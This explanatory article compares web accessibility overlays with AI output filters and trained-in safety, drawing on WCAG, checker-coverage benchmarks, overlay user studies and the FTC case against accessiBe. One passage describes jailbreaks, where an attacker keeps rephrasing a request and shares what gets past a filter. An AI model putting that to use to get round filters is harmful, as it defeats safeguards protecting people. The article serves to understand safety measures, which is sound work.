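# Add-on output filters and trained-in safety in AI, compared with web accessibility overlays

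## What are accessibility overlays, AI output filters and trained-in safety?

An accessibility overlay is a third-party script that changes a web page in the visitor's browser. Vendors sell overlays as a way to make a site accessible to people with disabilities. An output filter is a separate program that inspects what an AI model writes, and often what people ask it, and blocks or reroutes whatever it classes as harmful. Both are add-on layers, placed on or around a finished product to make it safe or compliant without changing the product itself. The owner can also change the product, as when a business repairs its website's code or an AI company trains its model to behave safely.

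### How a blind visitor uses a website

Blind people typically use a screen reader, which is software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display, relying on the structure and labels in the page's code. WebAIM's *Visual Disabilities*, a guide for web developers, lists several ways to get around a page with one. The user can listen from top to bottom, press the Tab key to move between links and form fields, or jump from heading to heading. In a video that accompanies *Perception*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, a blind man opens an encyclopedia-style article and the screen reader begins, "Link, heading level 2, Bird". It can announce that "Bird" is a heading, which a sighted reader would see at a glance, because the page's code labels it as one.

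So two pages that look identical can be very different to use. If a developer makes a title big and bold but doesn't mark it as a heading, screen reader users can't jump to it. Many users also call up a list of all the links on a page, without the surrounding text. Houston Christian University's *Screen readers don't read content like you do* gives a bad example in which twenty links all read "Click here". A picture needs a text alternative, usually called alt text, which is a short description in the code that the screen reader speaks in the picture's place. Keyboard users can't open a menu that opens only under a mouse pointer.

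### WCAG and its success criteria

The standard courts and regulators usually refer to is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, or WCAG. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, the current version, 2.2, has 13 guidelines under four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline has success criteria, each a single testable requirement, which determine whether a page conforms. W3C published version 2.0 in 2008, added 17 criteria in 2018 and nine more in 2023, and left the older ones almost unchanged.

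Each criterion belongs to level A, AA or AAA, with A the most basic. The levels are cumulative, so a page that fails one level A criterion does not conform at AA, even if it meets every applicable AA criterion. Most laws and policies that set a level require AA.

The first criterion, 1.1.1, shows what "testable" means in practice. It requires that an image or other non-text item has "a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose", with exceptions for cases such as pure decoration. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* gives the example of two sites that use the same picture of the world as a link. The right text is "International Travel" on a travel company's site, where the picture links to the international section, and "International Campuses" on a university's site. "Picture of a globe" would be accurate on both sites but would not help users decide whether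 to follow the link.

An automated checker, software that scans a page for WCAG failures without human judgement, can easily detect whether an image has a text alternative. Checking whether the text serves the image's purpose is harder, because the purpose depends on the site and what its author intended. A program might infer this from the rest of the page, but not from the image alone. W3C also counts some text alternatives as failures in themselves, such as a file name used as a description, or the word "spacer" on an invisible image that screen readers should skip.

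### What overlay vendors promise

Add-ons of this general kind are older than WCAG 2. The *Overlay Fact Sheet*, a statement critical of these products, traces them to the late 1990s, when Browsealoud and similar products added text-to-speech to websites. Later ones gave visitors a toolbar for changing font sizes and colours. Newer products run a script when the page loads that scans its code and tries to repair whatever gets in the way of a screen reader. This claim of automatic repair matters most for the comparison with AI. A W3C community group report (W3C, 2025), which does not have the status of a standard, notes that US regulators have used the term "overlay" without defining it precisely.

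accessiBe's advertising for its product accessWidget is a clear example of the sales pitch for overlays. The 2025 *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, quotes it at length. According to the advertising, a customer would install "one line of code". An interface for adjusting fonts, colours and spacing would immediately meet about 30% of WCAG's requirements, and an AI process would handle the other 70% within 48 hours, including keyboard navigation and accurate image descriptions. The software would then rescan the site every 24 hours for new content. The price was $490 a year for a site of under 1,000 pages. The FTC alleged that the compliance claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, accessiBe settled for $1 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

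Web developer Roselli (2015) was already criticizing overlays and collecting examples in *Be Wary of Add-on Accessibility* a decade before that settlement. Milder critics accept that an overlay may serve as a stopgap until someone makes permanent fixes, as in Practical Ecommerce's *You Can't Solve Accessibility with 1 Line of Code*, an article for online merchants.

### Language models, training and filters

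A language model is a program that continues text. It consists mostly of numbers, billions of them in a large model, which developers set with an automatic procedure. The program predicts each next word (strictly, each word fragment) in an enormous amount of text, and the procedure adjusts the numbers slightly after each prediction to make the correct word more likely. To answer a question, the finished model predicts one word, adds it to the text and predicts the next.

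A model with only this preparation will continue harmful text as readily as any other kind. Developers therefore train it further, for instance on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better, to make some kinds of reply likely and others rare. Trained-in safety is the safe behaviour that results from the model's training, without an outside check. Whatever makes the model refuse to help with weapons, for example, is learned rather than written in as a rule. It is mixed in with everything else the model has learned, and researchers can only partly explain how it works, so a developer who finds a bad habit can't fix it by correcting a single line.

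Suppose someone asks a chatbot for instructions for making a nerve agent. A model with effective safety training declines without writing them, and perhaps offers to explain the treaty that bans such weapons. A model without that training, but with an output filter, writes the instructions. The filter scores the draft before the user sees it and, if the score passes a threshold, replaces it with a stock message. (A filter that also checks requests can end the exchange before the model writes anything.) The two cases look much the same to the user. If the filter misses the draft, the user gets the instructions, because the model has no safety training to prevent it from writing them. The user also gets them if the trained model fails to decline and has no filter around it.

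The documentation of Drupal, a system for building websites, describes a simple version of such a layer. Each set of checks has its own threshold, and if one set crosses it, the remaining sets do not run and a stop message becomes the output. An administrator can also apply chosen checks to every AI request on the site, even if a feature's developer did not ask for them.

Drupal calls these checks "guardrails", a word that people use in at least two ways. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, use it for filters placed around an AI system, and note that most off-the-shelf models, including Claude and Gemini, have some. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, use it for training as well. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing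 added layers with training, so here a guardrail means any filter, rule or check placed around a model. Ramnauth and colleagues also point out that existing methods, both filters and training, mostly reduce risk by some measured amount and do not guarantee behaviour.

### False positives, false negatives and coverage

A filter might receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and flag 45. Of those 45, 15 are harmful and 30 are harmless, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. The 30 are false positives, harmless items that a filter or checker flags. The five harmful requests that got through are false negatives, real problems that a filter or checker misses. Coverage is the share of real problems that it detects, in this case 15 out of 20, or 75%.

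The filter flagged only about 3% of the harmless requests (30 of 980), but harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that they made up two thirds of everything it flagged. Lowering the threshold would probably catch some of the five harmful requests it missed, but it would also block more harmless requests from nurses.

Coverage depends on what one counts. Suppose the 15 requests the filter caught all asked for malicious software, while the five it missed fell under three other kinds of harm. The filter then covers 75% of the requests but only one of the four kinds of harm. Both figures are honest, but a vendor will tend to quote the first and a critic the second. Similarly, 15 images without alt text on a web page can count as 15 problems or as one failed criterion.

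### The comparison and its limits

In both fields, people add a separate layer because changing the underlying code or model is slow, costly or poorly understood. W3C notes that modifying a website's original code is not always feasible, and that business owners can see it as too expensive and time-consuming. It also cites a 2021 count in which the typical site drew on more than 20 outside streams of content and code, so an owner may not control much of what needs repair. Burt and colleagues, who work at the vendor Luminos.AI, give similar reasons for using AI filters. They say that making a model perfectly safe is extremely difficult, while a filter needs no retraining, teams can update it separately, and one set of filters can serve many uses. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay about safeguards much broader than output filters, makes a more principled case for a second line of defence.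 It argues that developers can catch and fix a model's misalignment (roughly, its pursuit of the wrong aims) even if they cannot reliably prevent it.

So far, the idea that AI safety can learn from web accessibility comes mainly from short essays by individual practitioners, and the closest of them make a related but different comparison. In *Safe on Paper*, pawn002 describes building a colour-contrast tool that spread through US federal agencies. The tool applied WCAG's contrast formula, which passes some colour combinations that people with low vision struggle to read. pawn002 argues that a model that passes its safety benchmarks is "safe" in the way a WCAG-compliant page is "accessible". The comparison is between AI evaluations and accessibility standards. *Automation Safety and the Overlay Fallacy*, by lalithaar, discusses overlays as a case of bad automation but does not take up AI filters.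 lalithaar sorts repairs into those a program may make (such as connecting a form field to its obvious label), those it may only suggest, and those it should leave to people (such as writing alt text). Burt and colleagues criticise filters but do not mention overlays.

A shared motive would not show much anyway, since some add-on layers, such as bicycle helmets, work well. The comparison is informative only if it identifies a cause of overlay failure that could also occur in AI and yields a prediction that evidence about AI could contradict.

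Overlays may fall short because they lack information. W3C expects alt text from a site's own authors to be better than alt text someone else adds later, because that person usually has no contact with the author and may miss what the image is for. If missing information is the main problem with overlays, filters should do worst when harm depends on who is asking and why, and much better when the text alone shows whether it is harmful. Burt and colleagues describe failures of the first kind, such as plausible but inaccurate medical guidance that contains no forbidden word, but they offer no measurements. Another possible problem is that overlays lead owners to neglect the sites themselves. The University of Michigan's *Use of Overlays* warns that overlays may draw time and resources away from making the university's own sites accessible. An AI company might likewise train its models less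 carefully because it has a filter, but only evidence from AI companies could show whether this happens.

Overlays try to repair a page, while filters block an answer, which complicates any inference from one field to the other. An overlay has to produce the words "International Campuses" for the picture of the world. With the nerve agent request, a filter only has to recognise the danger and stop the answer, which is normally easier than writing a good one. Poor repairs by overlays are therefore weak evidence that filters will be poor at blocking.

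The other difference, which has the opposite effect, is that people try to defeat filters. Images without alt text don't adapt to evade a scan, so a coverage figure from a fair sample of web pages should hold reasonably well for similar pages next month. But the person who wants the nerve agent instructions can keep rephrasing the request and share whatever works, so a filter with 99% coverage on ordinary harmful requests could still fail against one patient attacker. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests.

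## How many accessibility problems can an automated checker find?

An overlay can automatically repair only the faults it detects, so the coverage of automated checkers roughly limits what it can fix. Published coverage figures range from under 15% to almost 90%. Much of that spread comes from what researchers count and which pages they test, though the tools also differ in quality.

### What a program can decide from a page's code

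A conventional checker loads a page and applies a fixed list of rules to each element in its code. Some rules give a definite answer. An image either has a text alternative or it doesn't. Contrast is a matter of arithmetic: WCAG gives every colour a luminance L, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the contrast ratio between two colours is

(L of the lighter colour + 0.05) ÷ (L of the darker colour + 0.05).

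Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1. On a white background, the grey #777777 has a ratio of 4.48 and fails, while #767676 has a ratio of 4.54 and passes. A program can easily detect this difference, which hardly anyone could see by eye. Checking contrast automatically is harder when text lies over a photograph or a video, because there is no single background colour to measure.

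Whether a text alternative suits its image is a matter of judgement, since the same picture of a globe can link to different pages on different sites. Reading order also requires judgement. A screen reader follows the order of the code, but styling can put elements anywhere on the screen. Suppose a shop's code lists three products and then three prices, and styling places each price under its product. Sighted customers see matched pairs, while screen reader users hear three names followed by three prices. A checker can easily extract that order, but it can't identify the order as wrong without information about which price belongs to which product.

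Other faults exist only while someone is using the page. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialog box that opens with correct labels but leaves the keyboard focus, the point where key presses take effect, on the page behind it. A blind user may be unable to reach the box, but a scan of the page's code at any one moment can miss the fault.

Karl Groves, who has built checkers, sorted WCAG's level A and AA criteria by how far software can test them. Roselli's *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat!* quotes his conclusion that no tool can meaningfully test nine of the criteria and that a person has to verify a tool's results on another 13.

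### Counting problems and counting kinds of problem

Coverage by instance, the share of individual problems a checker finds, depends on the site as much as on the software. Suppose a page has 100 problems, of which 80 are low-contrast text and the other 20 are of ten different kinds, two of each. A checker that detects only low contrast finds 80% of the problems but only one of the 11 kinds, or 9%. If the owner then corrects the colours, the same checker finds none of the remaining 20 problems.

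Counting by criterion avoids that difficulty but creates others. Lempola, Poranen and Zhang's *Comparing automatic accessibility testing tools* counts a criterion as covered if a tool runs at least one test for it, even if the test catches only a small part of what the criterion requires. By that measure, IBM's checker covered 31 of the 78 criteria in WCAG 2.1, WAVE and LERA covered 22 each, and the three together covered 37. Without the tests that only alert a person to a possible fault, WAVE's count drops to 13, or one sixth of the criteria. Fischer, Lundell and Gamalielsson's *Coverage of web accessibility guidelines provided by automated checking tools* (2025) also reports one sixth for the checkers they ran on Swedish public-sector websites.

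Automated checkers differ in which criteria they assign a fault to. Lempola and colleagues found that WAVE lists a missing form label under four criteria, LERA under two and IBM's checker under one.

When a vendor advertises that its tool finds some percentage of "issues", buyers can't be sure what it is counting. Roselli's *What Does X% of Issues Mean?* reports an informal Twitter poll in which 43% of 206 respondents took "issues" to mean WCAG success criteria and 38% took it to mean the tool's own list of checks. A developer estimating the work ahead needs a count of instances, while a company checking whether its site conforms needs a count of success criteria.

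### What the benchmarks found

In *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* (2013), Vigo, Brown and Conway used both counts to compare six tools with three human experts on nine pages from three Australian websites: the Prime Minister's, Perth's public transport service and Vision Australia, an organisation for blind people. The experts found violations of 26 criteria. Each tool covered between 23% and 50% of the criteria and caught between 14% and 38% of the individual violations. The count by criterion is higher here because a tool counts as covering a criterion even if it misses most of the violations under it.

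In *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*, Groves points out that three of the study's six tools did not test the page as the browser builds it, which is the version visitors use. Groves also objects that the experts followed no documented method and that the study itself calls their total an estimate. These are reasons not to read much into the exact percentages. But no tool caught more than 38%, so even the three that tested the built page missed most of what the experts found.

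The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built a web page with 143 deliberate accessibility barriers in 19 categories, so it knew in advance what there was to find. GDS's *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017) reports that ten tools together found 71% of the barriers. The best single tool found 37%, or 41% counting prompts for a human check. All ten missed links distinguished from the surrounding text only by colour. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* gives later results for 13 tools and 142 barriers. Individual tools found 13% to 40%, and the best reached 50% with prompts included.

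A page like this measures the range of faults a tool can recognise, since common faults don't dominate it as they do on real sites. In a comment on GDS's article, Steve Green noted that the page had no date pickers, carousels or custom form controls, which tools handle poorly and which caused many of the serious failures Green saw in practice. Green thought their absence made the tools' scores flattering.

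The best-known higher figure comes from Deque, a company that sells accessibility checkers. *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report*, which Deque published in 2021, pooled more than 2,000 audits that combined the company's axe software with testing by hand. The audits covered over 13,000 pages and found 294,958 issues, of which the software found 57.38%. The software found issues under only 16 of the 50 criteria at levels A and AA, or 32%. Much of the gap between the two percentages comes from low contrast, which accounted for 30% of all issues and which the software caught 83% of the time. The software found none of the 9,553 problems with focus order, the order in which the Tab key moves through a page. It found 234 of the 9,412 failures under the criterion on keyboard use, which still counts as one of the 16.

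Deque argues for counting instances because ten unlabelled form fields take more work to fix than one. That is reasonable for planning. The company counted a fault in a shared header or menu only once, and says counting every repeat would have raised the percentage. But Deque also recommends working through issues "in order of severity or impact", and the 57% figure gives a harmless fault the same weight as one that stops a customer from paying. An earlier version of axe found 29% on GDS's page, where contrast counts for much less.

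Steve Faulkner, an accessibility specialist, raised another objection in a 2023 conference talk that Roselli quotes. Deque's total included 34,488 issues under criterion 4.1.1, "Parsing", which concerned errors in the code itself and which W3C has since retired. Faulkner's slides put the software's share at 31% without it. The subtraction gives a different answer:

- All issues: 294,958 − 34,488 = 260,470
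- Issues the software found: 169,242 − 31,137 = 138,105
- Coverage: 138,105 ÷ 260,470 = 53.0%

Faulkner's exact figure, 31.16%, matches a different calculation, which sets Parsing to zero and averages the software's percentages for the 15 criteria named in Deque's table. That average gives page language, with 2,173 issues, as much weight as contrast, with 88,714. Faulkner is right that the jump from about 30% to 57% came from a change in what Deque counted, but Parsing, the retired criterion, has little to do with it. Removing contrast as well as Parsing lowers coverage much more, to about 37%.

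### What language models have changed

Fixed rules can't judge whether a description fits a picture, but a language model that can also process images often can, at least when the page gives it enough context. In an early study in 2025, López-Gil and Pereira used a model to test three criteria (text alternatives, the purpose of links, and the marking of passages in another language) and detected 87.2% of problems across their test cases. Van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues (2026) summarise that study in *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing*, along with one by Hinderks and colleagues in which GPT-4o found 88% of planted violations and Google's checker Lighthouse found 24%. They say the second study used a representative selection of criteria, but not how many.

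A checker's detection rate on some criteria may not carry over to others. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026), a review of 33 studies, reports that a checker called GenA11y detected 87.61% of problems, against 38.20% for the next best tool. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) tested GenA11y with newer models on ten criteria, most of which require testing how a page behaves in use. It detected 31.0% on average. GenA11y's instructions addressed only four of the ten criteria, and it examined code and screenshots without operating the page.

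Zhong and colleagues built InterA11y to close that gap. It is an agent, meaning a language model that can take actions and use the results to decide what to do next. It has written instructions for all ten criteria and tools for pressing keys, reading a simulated screen reader's output or viewing the page in shades of grey. To test whether a chart relies on colour alone, for instance, it can check whether the categories are still distinct in grey. The researchers tested it on 197 elements from 54 real pages, which accessibility experts had labelled. It found 79.0% of the faults, and about 7% of its reports were false positives. The best existing language-model checker found 44.4%.

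The 79% is again an average across very different kinds of problem. InterA11y caught nearly all problems with text alternatives and links, but only 52.7% of those with keyboard use and focus, and half of those with cues and feedback, such as error messages. The pages were saved copies, so the test left out anything that needed a login or a working server.

In an earlier experiment by Zhong and colleagues, on the 682 small test cases they used to develop the system, better instructions produced the largest gain in coverage, from 31.0% to 64.2%. Letting the models operate the page produced the largest drop in false positives, from 26.7% of reports to 9.4%. The same models made fewer mistakes once they could gather more evidence, which supports the idea that automated tools fall short partly because they lack information.

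An automated checker doesn't always need a language model. Ge and colleagues wrote rules about sequences of events, such as that keyboard focus must move into a dialog when it opens. Their program pressed keys at random on 31 generated websites and checked for violations. It reported 309 failures, 274 of them real. The team sorted failures by their effect on navigation and did not count WCAG criteria, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others.

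False positives were a much bigger problem in the pilot by van de Hoef and colleagues. A locally hosted version of Copilot located about 60% of the faulty code on two university web pages that auditors had already examined. But its precision in naming the criterion the code violated (the share of its findings that were correct) was 4.5% on one page and 2.4% on the other. The test took place some time after the audits, which may explain part of the mismatch, though surely not most of it. The pilot covered a selection of criteria that normally need a human auditor, but the paper does not report how many.

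A precision figure also depends on how real faults are identified. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) compared a language model with a rule-based checker on 662 samples, sorted into three broad categories instead of individual criteria. The model's precision was about 50% when measured against the rule-based checker's output, so some of its apparent false positives could be real faults that the checker missed. In the syntax category, the model flagged 91% of cases and the checker flagged 45%, but without a human audit we can't tell how much of the difference is error.

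### When a passing score becomes the goal

A checker's score covers only what the checker can test, and the quickest way to improve it often doesn't help visitors. If a tool reports that a photograph has no text alternative, a developer can type "image" and the warning will usually disappear. A screen reader user then hears "image" but doesn't learn what the photograph shows.

Roselli (2023), in *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, documents a real page with a good score and serious faults. Roselli reviewed the home page of a popular website by hand and found 37 distinct failures under 18 criteria. Four free tools, plus a fifth that another tester ran a few days later, found between zero and five. WAVE was the one that found none, once Roselli had set aside a third-party anti-spam widget. Yet Roselli rated two of the failures critical, meaning that some users could not complete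 a task at all:

- With the page enlarged to 200%, the last item in the navigation menu lay outside the window, and no amount of scrolling brought it into view.
- With the menu open in a narrow window, the keyboard focus could move to links hidden behind it.

This was one reviewer's assessment of one page, and nobody checked it. WAVE also raised six alerts for a person to look into, but a manager who looks only at the error count would see zero. Conffab's recorded talk *A false sense of accessibility* presents a more extreme case, in which a page that people can't use gets a perfect Lighthouse score.

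It is less clear how often organisations work towards the score. Microassist, a consultancy, describes a period when many of the people bringing accessibility complaints used automated scanners to choose their targets. Organisations responded by fixing only what the scanners flagged, which for a while was enough to keep complaints away. On the Swedish public-sector sites that Fischer and colleagues examined, most tools reported a median of two or fewer violated criteria. The tools cover a sixth of the criteria, so these low counts don't show that the sites were close to compliance. They also don't show that anyone was aiming for a low count. Groves doubts that reliance on scanners is the usual problem, because in Groves's experience many organisations do no accessibility testing at all.

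Checkers are still useful. *Automated testing won't solve web accessibility* argues that they work best at preventing regressions, which are faults that reappear in a site that previously worked well. A team that has tested its site with disabled people can run a checker after every change and catch a deleted label the same day. The checker's low coverage does less harm in this case because people have already examined what the software can't.

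## Do overlays make websites usable for disabled people?

Overlays repair some faults, mostly simple ones. But in the studies so far, they left many serious faults in place, and most of the blind and low-vision people who had tried overlay features rated them ineffective. The research is small and almost entirely about visual impairment, so it offers little evidence about people who are deaf, can't use a mouse or have trouble reading.

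### What the script does to a page

An overlay's script looks for faults much as a checker does, then repairs the copy of the page in the visitor's browser. The site's own code stays the same, as the University of Minnesota's *6 Reasons to Avoid Using Web Accessibility Overlays* (2022) points out, so the faults come back if the owner cancels the subscription.

A vendor's product description on AppSumo, a marketplace for business software, says the first scan of a page waits until the page has loaded and the browser is idle. The vendor then stores the repairs and delivers them to later visitors within milliseconds, without a new scan. The product starts from axe's rules and adds image analysis to catch problems such as text that passes the contrast formula but is still hard to read.

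Most repairs add or change attributes, which are small pieces of information attached to page elements. If an image has no alt text, the overlay can run image recognition and insert the result. If a form field has no label, the overlay can use the words next to the field as the label. Perkins Access, an accessibility consultancy, notes that visitors don't see these repairs happen. Many products also include a toolbar, which usually opens from a floating button. Some toolbars have profiles, such as "blind", that switch on several settings at once.

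Suppose a clothing shop's website sells a shirt in three shades, and customers choose a shade by clicking a small photograph of the shirt in that shade. The developer made the photographs clickable but didn't add alt text or mark them as buttons. Customers with a mouse and good eyesight won't notice anything wrong. Keyboard users can't reach the photographs, and a screen reader may skip them or read out a file name.

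A script can repair much of this. It can usually detect that an image responds to clicks, mark it as a button, let the Tab key reach it and make the Enter key do what a click does. None of those steps depends on what the picture is for. But the button also needs a name. Image recognition might produce "blue shirt", but all three shirts are blue, so the customer hears "blue shirt, button" three times. The shop calls the shades Harbour, Ink and Slate. A good language model could probably match those names to the photographs if they appear somewhere on the page, but the owner has to supply them if they exist only in the shop's stock list.

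Roselli (2020), in *#accessiBe Will Get You Sued*, recorded how accessiBe's overlay changed the logo links on two websites. One link had no name, and the overlay named it "Neil Patel: Helping You Succeed Through Online Marketing!" The overlay changed the other link's name from "DealerOn DealerOn DealerOn" to "DealerOn DealerOn Websites, SEO, and SEM for Car Dealers". The first change is better than nothing, but the second is hard to call an improvement, and a listener can't tell from either name where the link goes.

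### How a repair can make things worse

A wrong repair can do more harm than a missing one, because the user has no reason to doubt it. Kubesch installed several overlays on a copy of a German music festival's website and gives examples in *Accessibility Overlays through a Scientific Lens*, a talk about a master's thesis. One overlay described an illustration of a human ear as "A close-up of a cat's face". It described another picture as a group of people in a room, without mentioning that they were all holding instruments. Today's image models would probably describe both correctly, but they still couldn't give the names of the shop's three shades unless someone provided them.

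The same talk shows an overlay damaging a page's structure. The overlay turned a bold sentence in the middle of a paragraph into a heading, and on the festival's press page it did the same to PDF links and the cookie notice's text. Someone who navigates by jumping between headings would have to step through all of these, and one participant said that a thousand headings don't help anyone get an overview.

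Some overlay repairs solve part of a problem but introduce another. The festival website's menu appeared at the side of the screen, but its code came last on the page, so screen reader users had to go to the bottom to find it. One overlay correctly moved the keyboard focus into the menu when it opened. But it treated the menu as a pop-up that closes after a few seconds, and screen reader users sometimes ended up elsewhere on the page.

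Overlays can also do harm by conflicting with software the visitor already uses. A screen reader has its own keyboard commands, which its users know by heart, and an overlay can assign different actions to the same keys. Keith Bundy, a blind accessibility consultant with more than 35 years' experience of screen readers, described this problem in 2021 for Siteimprove, which sells competing products. According to Siteimprove's *A guide to accessibility overlays*, Bundy found that an overlay's shortcuts and menus could override a visitor's own settings. An overlay with a built-in "screen reader mode" can also talk over the visitor's screen reader.

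In a complaint that Roselli reproduces, a blind customer of the retailer Masterbuilt alleged that accessiBe's screen reader mode made the store unusable. The mode read out the text of a product page, but the customer's screen reader then skipped past every control on the page to the browser's "back" button, so the customer could not put anything in the cart. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but if it is accurate, an owner who switched the mode on and listened for a minute could easily have thought it was working.

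### Tests that count faults

The technical tests measure WCAG failures, with or without an overlay, and don't record whether disabled people can complete a task.

Kubesch found that the festival site failed 26 success criteria at levels A and AA. With the overlays installed, two of those criteria passed. One overlay made two other criteria fail through heavy use of ARIA, a set of attributes that describe a page to screen readers and similar software. That left 24 or 26 failures, depending on the product. Kubesch did not open the toolbars for this test, so it covers only the automatic repairs. Counting by criterion also misses partial repairs, such as correct descriptions for nine images out of ten.

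For *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, Hartman and Gorichanaz (2025) built two websites with known errors and added three overlays to them. Automated checks indicated that the overlays had improved accessibility, but manual testing with a keyboard and screen reader revealed that major errors remained. The overlays did best with alt text and form fields, but had substantial drawbacks even there. Their longer paper, *Future Imperfect?* (2026), covers tests on various devices and platforms. The overlays corrected some moderate errors that have simple solutions, but many severe ones remained, even on pages that an overlay reported to be "100% compliant".

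This is the best technical evidence available. It is recent and covers three products, and the researchers knew which faults were present. But they also chose those faults, as the British government did for its test page, so an overlay might repair a quite different proportion of the faults on an ordinary shop's site.

A gap between the automated and manual results is to be expected, because an overlay that uses a checker's rules to find faults will tend to remove the faults that checkers report. One overlay may also have been designed to alter a checker's results. In 2020 Roselli noticed that accessiBe's script changed its behaviour when someone ran the checker WAVE on a page. The hidden text that named DealerOn's logo link became ".smmy 6za", and the script contained a function called "runWaveProcess". Roselli allows that this could have been a bug, but WAVE displayed a warning that accessiBe's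 product might interfere with its results, so a before-and-after comparison made with WAVE would not have been reliable.

A language model with more freedom can remove far more of the problems that checkers detect. *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) describes a system that goes well beyond most overlays by rewriting whole pages. The researchers tested it on three kinds of page from each of three shopping sites. On an Amazon product page, the checker Lighthouse found 16 violations in the original, one in a version the model had regenerated and three in a version it had only reorganised. Hartman and Gorichanaz's results suggest, however, that it would take manual testing to find out how much easier the pages had become to use.

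Equal Entry's *The Infamous Eyebobs Web Accessibility Lawsuit* reports that Karl Groves, an expert witness in the case, examined 50 websites that used accessiBe and found them neither better nor worse than the web as a whole.

This doesn't quite show that the overlay had no effect. It made no overall difference if the 50 sites were of average accessibility before they installed it, but it helped if they were worse than average. They may well have been worse, because businesses often buy an overlay after receiving a complaint. In a 2021 statement that Roselli quotes, accessiBe's chief executive said that customers facing lawsuits had come to the company with their legal problems already under way. But average accessibility is low. Kubesch cites a count in which 96.3% of the top million websites had accessibility errors. accessiBe was promising full compliance, and its customers' sites were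 no closer to it than other sites.

### What users and practitioners report

For *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays* (2024), Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people, recruited through disability organisations, and interviewed 12 of them. Of the 34 who had used an overlay's features, 16 rated them "not at all effective", eight "not very effective", seven "somewhat effective" and three "very effective". Twenty of the 47 said that overlays had led them to abandon websites or visit them less. Their most common reason was that the site had become less accessible than before. CREATE's *Alumni Spotlight* (2024), which includes Shinohara's own summary, makes the stronger claim that these respondents stopped using the sites.

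The problems that respondents reported most often were these:

| Problem on sites with an overlay | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wrong reading or focus order | 64% |
| Missing or incorrect labels on fields | 62% |
| Overlay's screen reader conflicting with the user's own | 51% |
| Missing or broken links | 49% |
| Poor keyboard access | 49% |

Some problems in this table, such as wrong focus order and missing labels, are also common on sites without overlays, and in many cases the overlay may only have failed to repair them. But the conflict between two screen readers can happen only when the overlay adds a second one. About half of the respondents had experienced this conflict. In the interviews, people described several voices competing and keyboard commands that stopped working as they expected.

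The researchers also found that respondents visited sites less often after an overlay appeared. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's "before" answer with the same person's "after" answer, and reported Z = 1.9, p = .028 and an effect size r of .6. This is weaker evidence than it looks. With Z = 1.9, a p-value of .028 comes from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility of a decrease. The two-sided value is about .057, just above the usual cutoff of .05. The usual formula for the effect size is r = Z ÷ √N, where N is the number of people, so the reported figures imply

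N = (1.9 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 10.

The test leaves out people whose answers didn't change, which may be why the number is so small. A one-sided test is defensible if the researchers expected a decrease from the start. Still, the 20 reports of leaving or cutting back are better evidence than the significance test, even though they relied on memory.

Kubesch observed 21 people with permanent visual impairments as they used versions of the festival site with overlays installed. They then answered standard usability questionnaires. Scores were highest among participants who never noticed an overlay, lower among those who noticed one, lower again among those who interacted with it, and lowest among those who activated it. The average score was between "okay" and "good", below the acceptable level. *¿Las capas de accesibilidad sirven para algo?* (2024) quotes Kubesch's thesis as calling usability and user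 experience "marginal at best".

Participants chose how much to use the overlay, so these results don't show that using it more caused more harm. The overlay may have made things worse for the people who used it more, or they may have tried the accessibility button because they were already struggling with the page. Kubesch's observations of particular failures, such as the misplaced headings, don't depend on this comparison.

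Kubesch reports that 36% of the 21 participants never detected an overlay, but 36% of 21 isn't a whole number, so the figure may count something else, such as visits. One overlay announced its screen reader mode in English on a German site. A participant with low vision saw the button with a stick figure on it but didn't know what it was for.

Even so, a third of the participants wanted overlays in future. Six wanted one in addition to their own settings and devices, and one wanted only an overlay, despite never having noticed one during the study. Eleven preferred to keep using their own settings and devices, two declined to comment, and one was unsure. Kubesch suggests that people who volunteer for such research tend to be positive about new products, and that people who regularly encounter inaccessible websites will be hopeful about a product that is supposed to fix them. Both explanations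 are plausible, but some of these participants may simply have found the toolbar useful.

Professional opinion is more negative. WebAIM's *Survey of Web Accessibility Practitioners #3 Results* covers 758 people who responded in January 2021. WebAIM reports that 67% rated overlays and similar tools "not very" or "not at all" effective, although the figures in its table add up to 69%. Among respondents with disabilities, 72% gave those ratings. The respondents know the subject well, but nearly half were accessibility experts, consultants or leads, whose work overlay vendors claim to make unnecessary. The sample was also uncontrolled, and the survey predates the language models that vendors now use. The survey is good evidence that the profession distrusted overlays in 2021, but it adds little to the tests as evidence of how well overlays work.

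### What vendors say in reply

Vendors argue that overlays are fast and cheap, and a script can label a thousand images sooner than a person can. But some of the people Makati and colleagues surveyed gave slow, buggy pages and disruptive prompts as reasons for leaving.

In marketing material among the FTC's documents on the company, accessiBe claims that its product "significantly cuts the costs" of making a site accessible. None of the studies measured this. The only direct comparison comes from a New York skin clinic that is suing accessiBe. In its complaint, which Roselli quotes, the clinic says it paid another firm $3,500 to repair its website by hand, including testing by a legally blind person. That is about the price of seven years on accessiBe's $490-a-year plan. For a small site like this one, an overlay is cheaper at first, but the saving isn't enormous. The clinic also says that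 a later audit found dozens of failures on pages that accessiBe's audit had passed.

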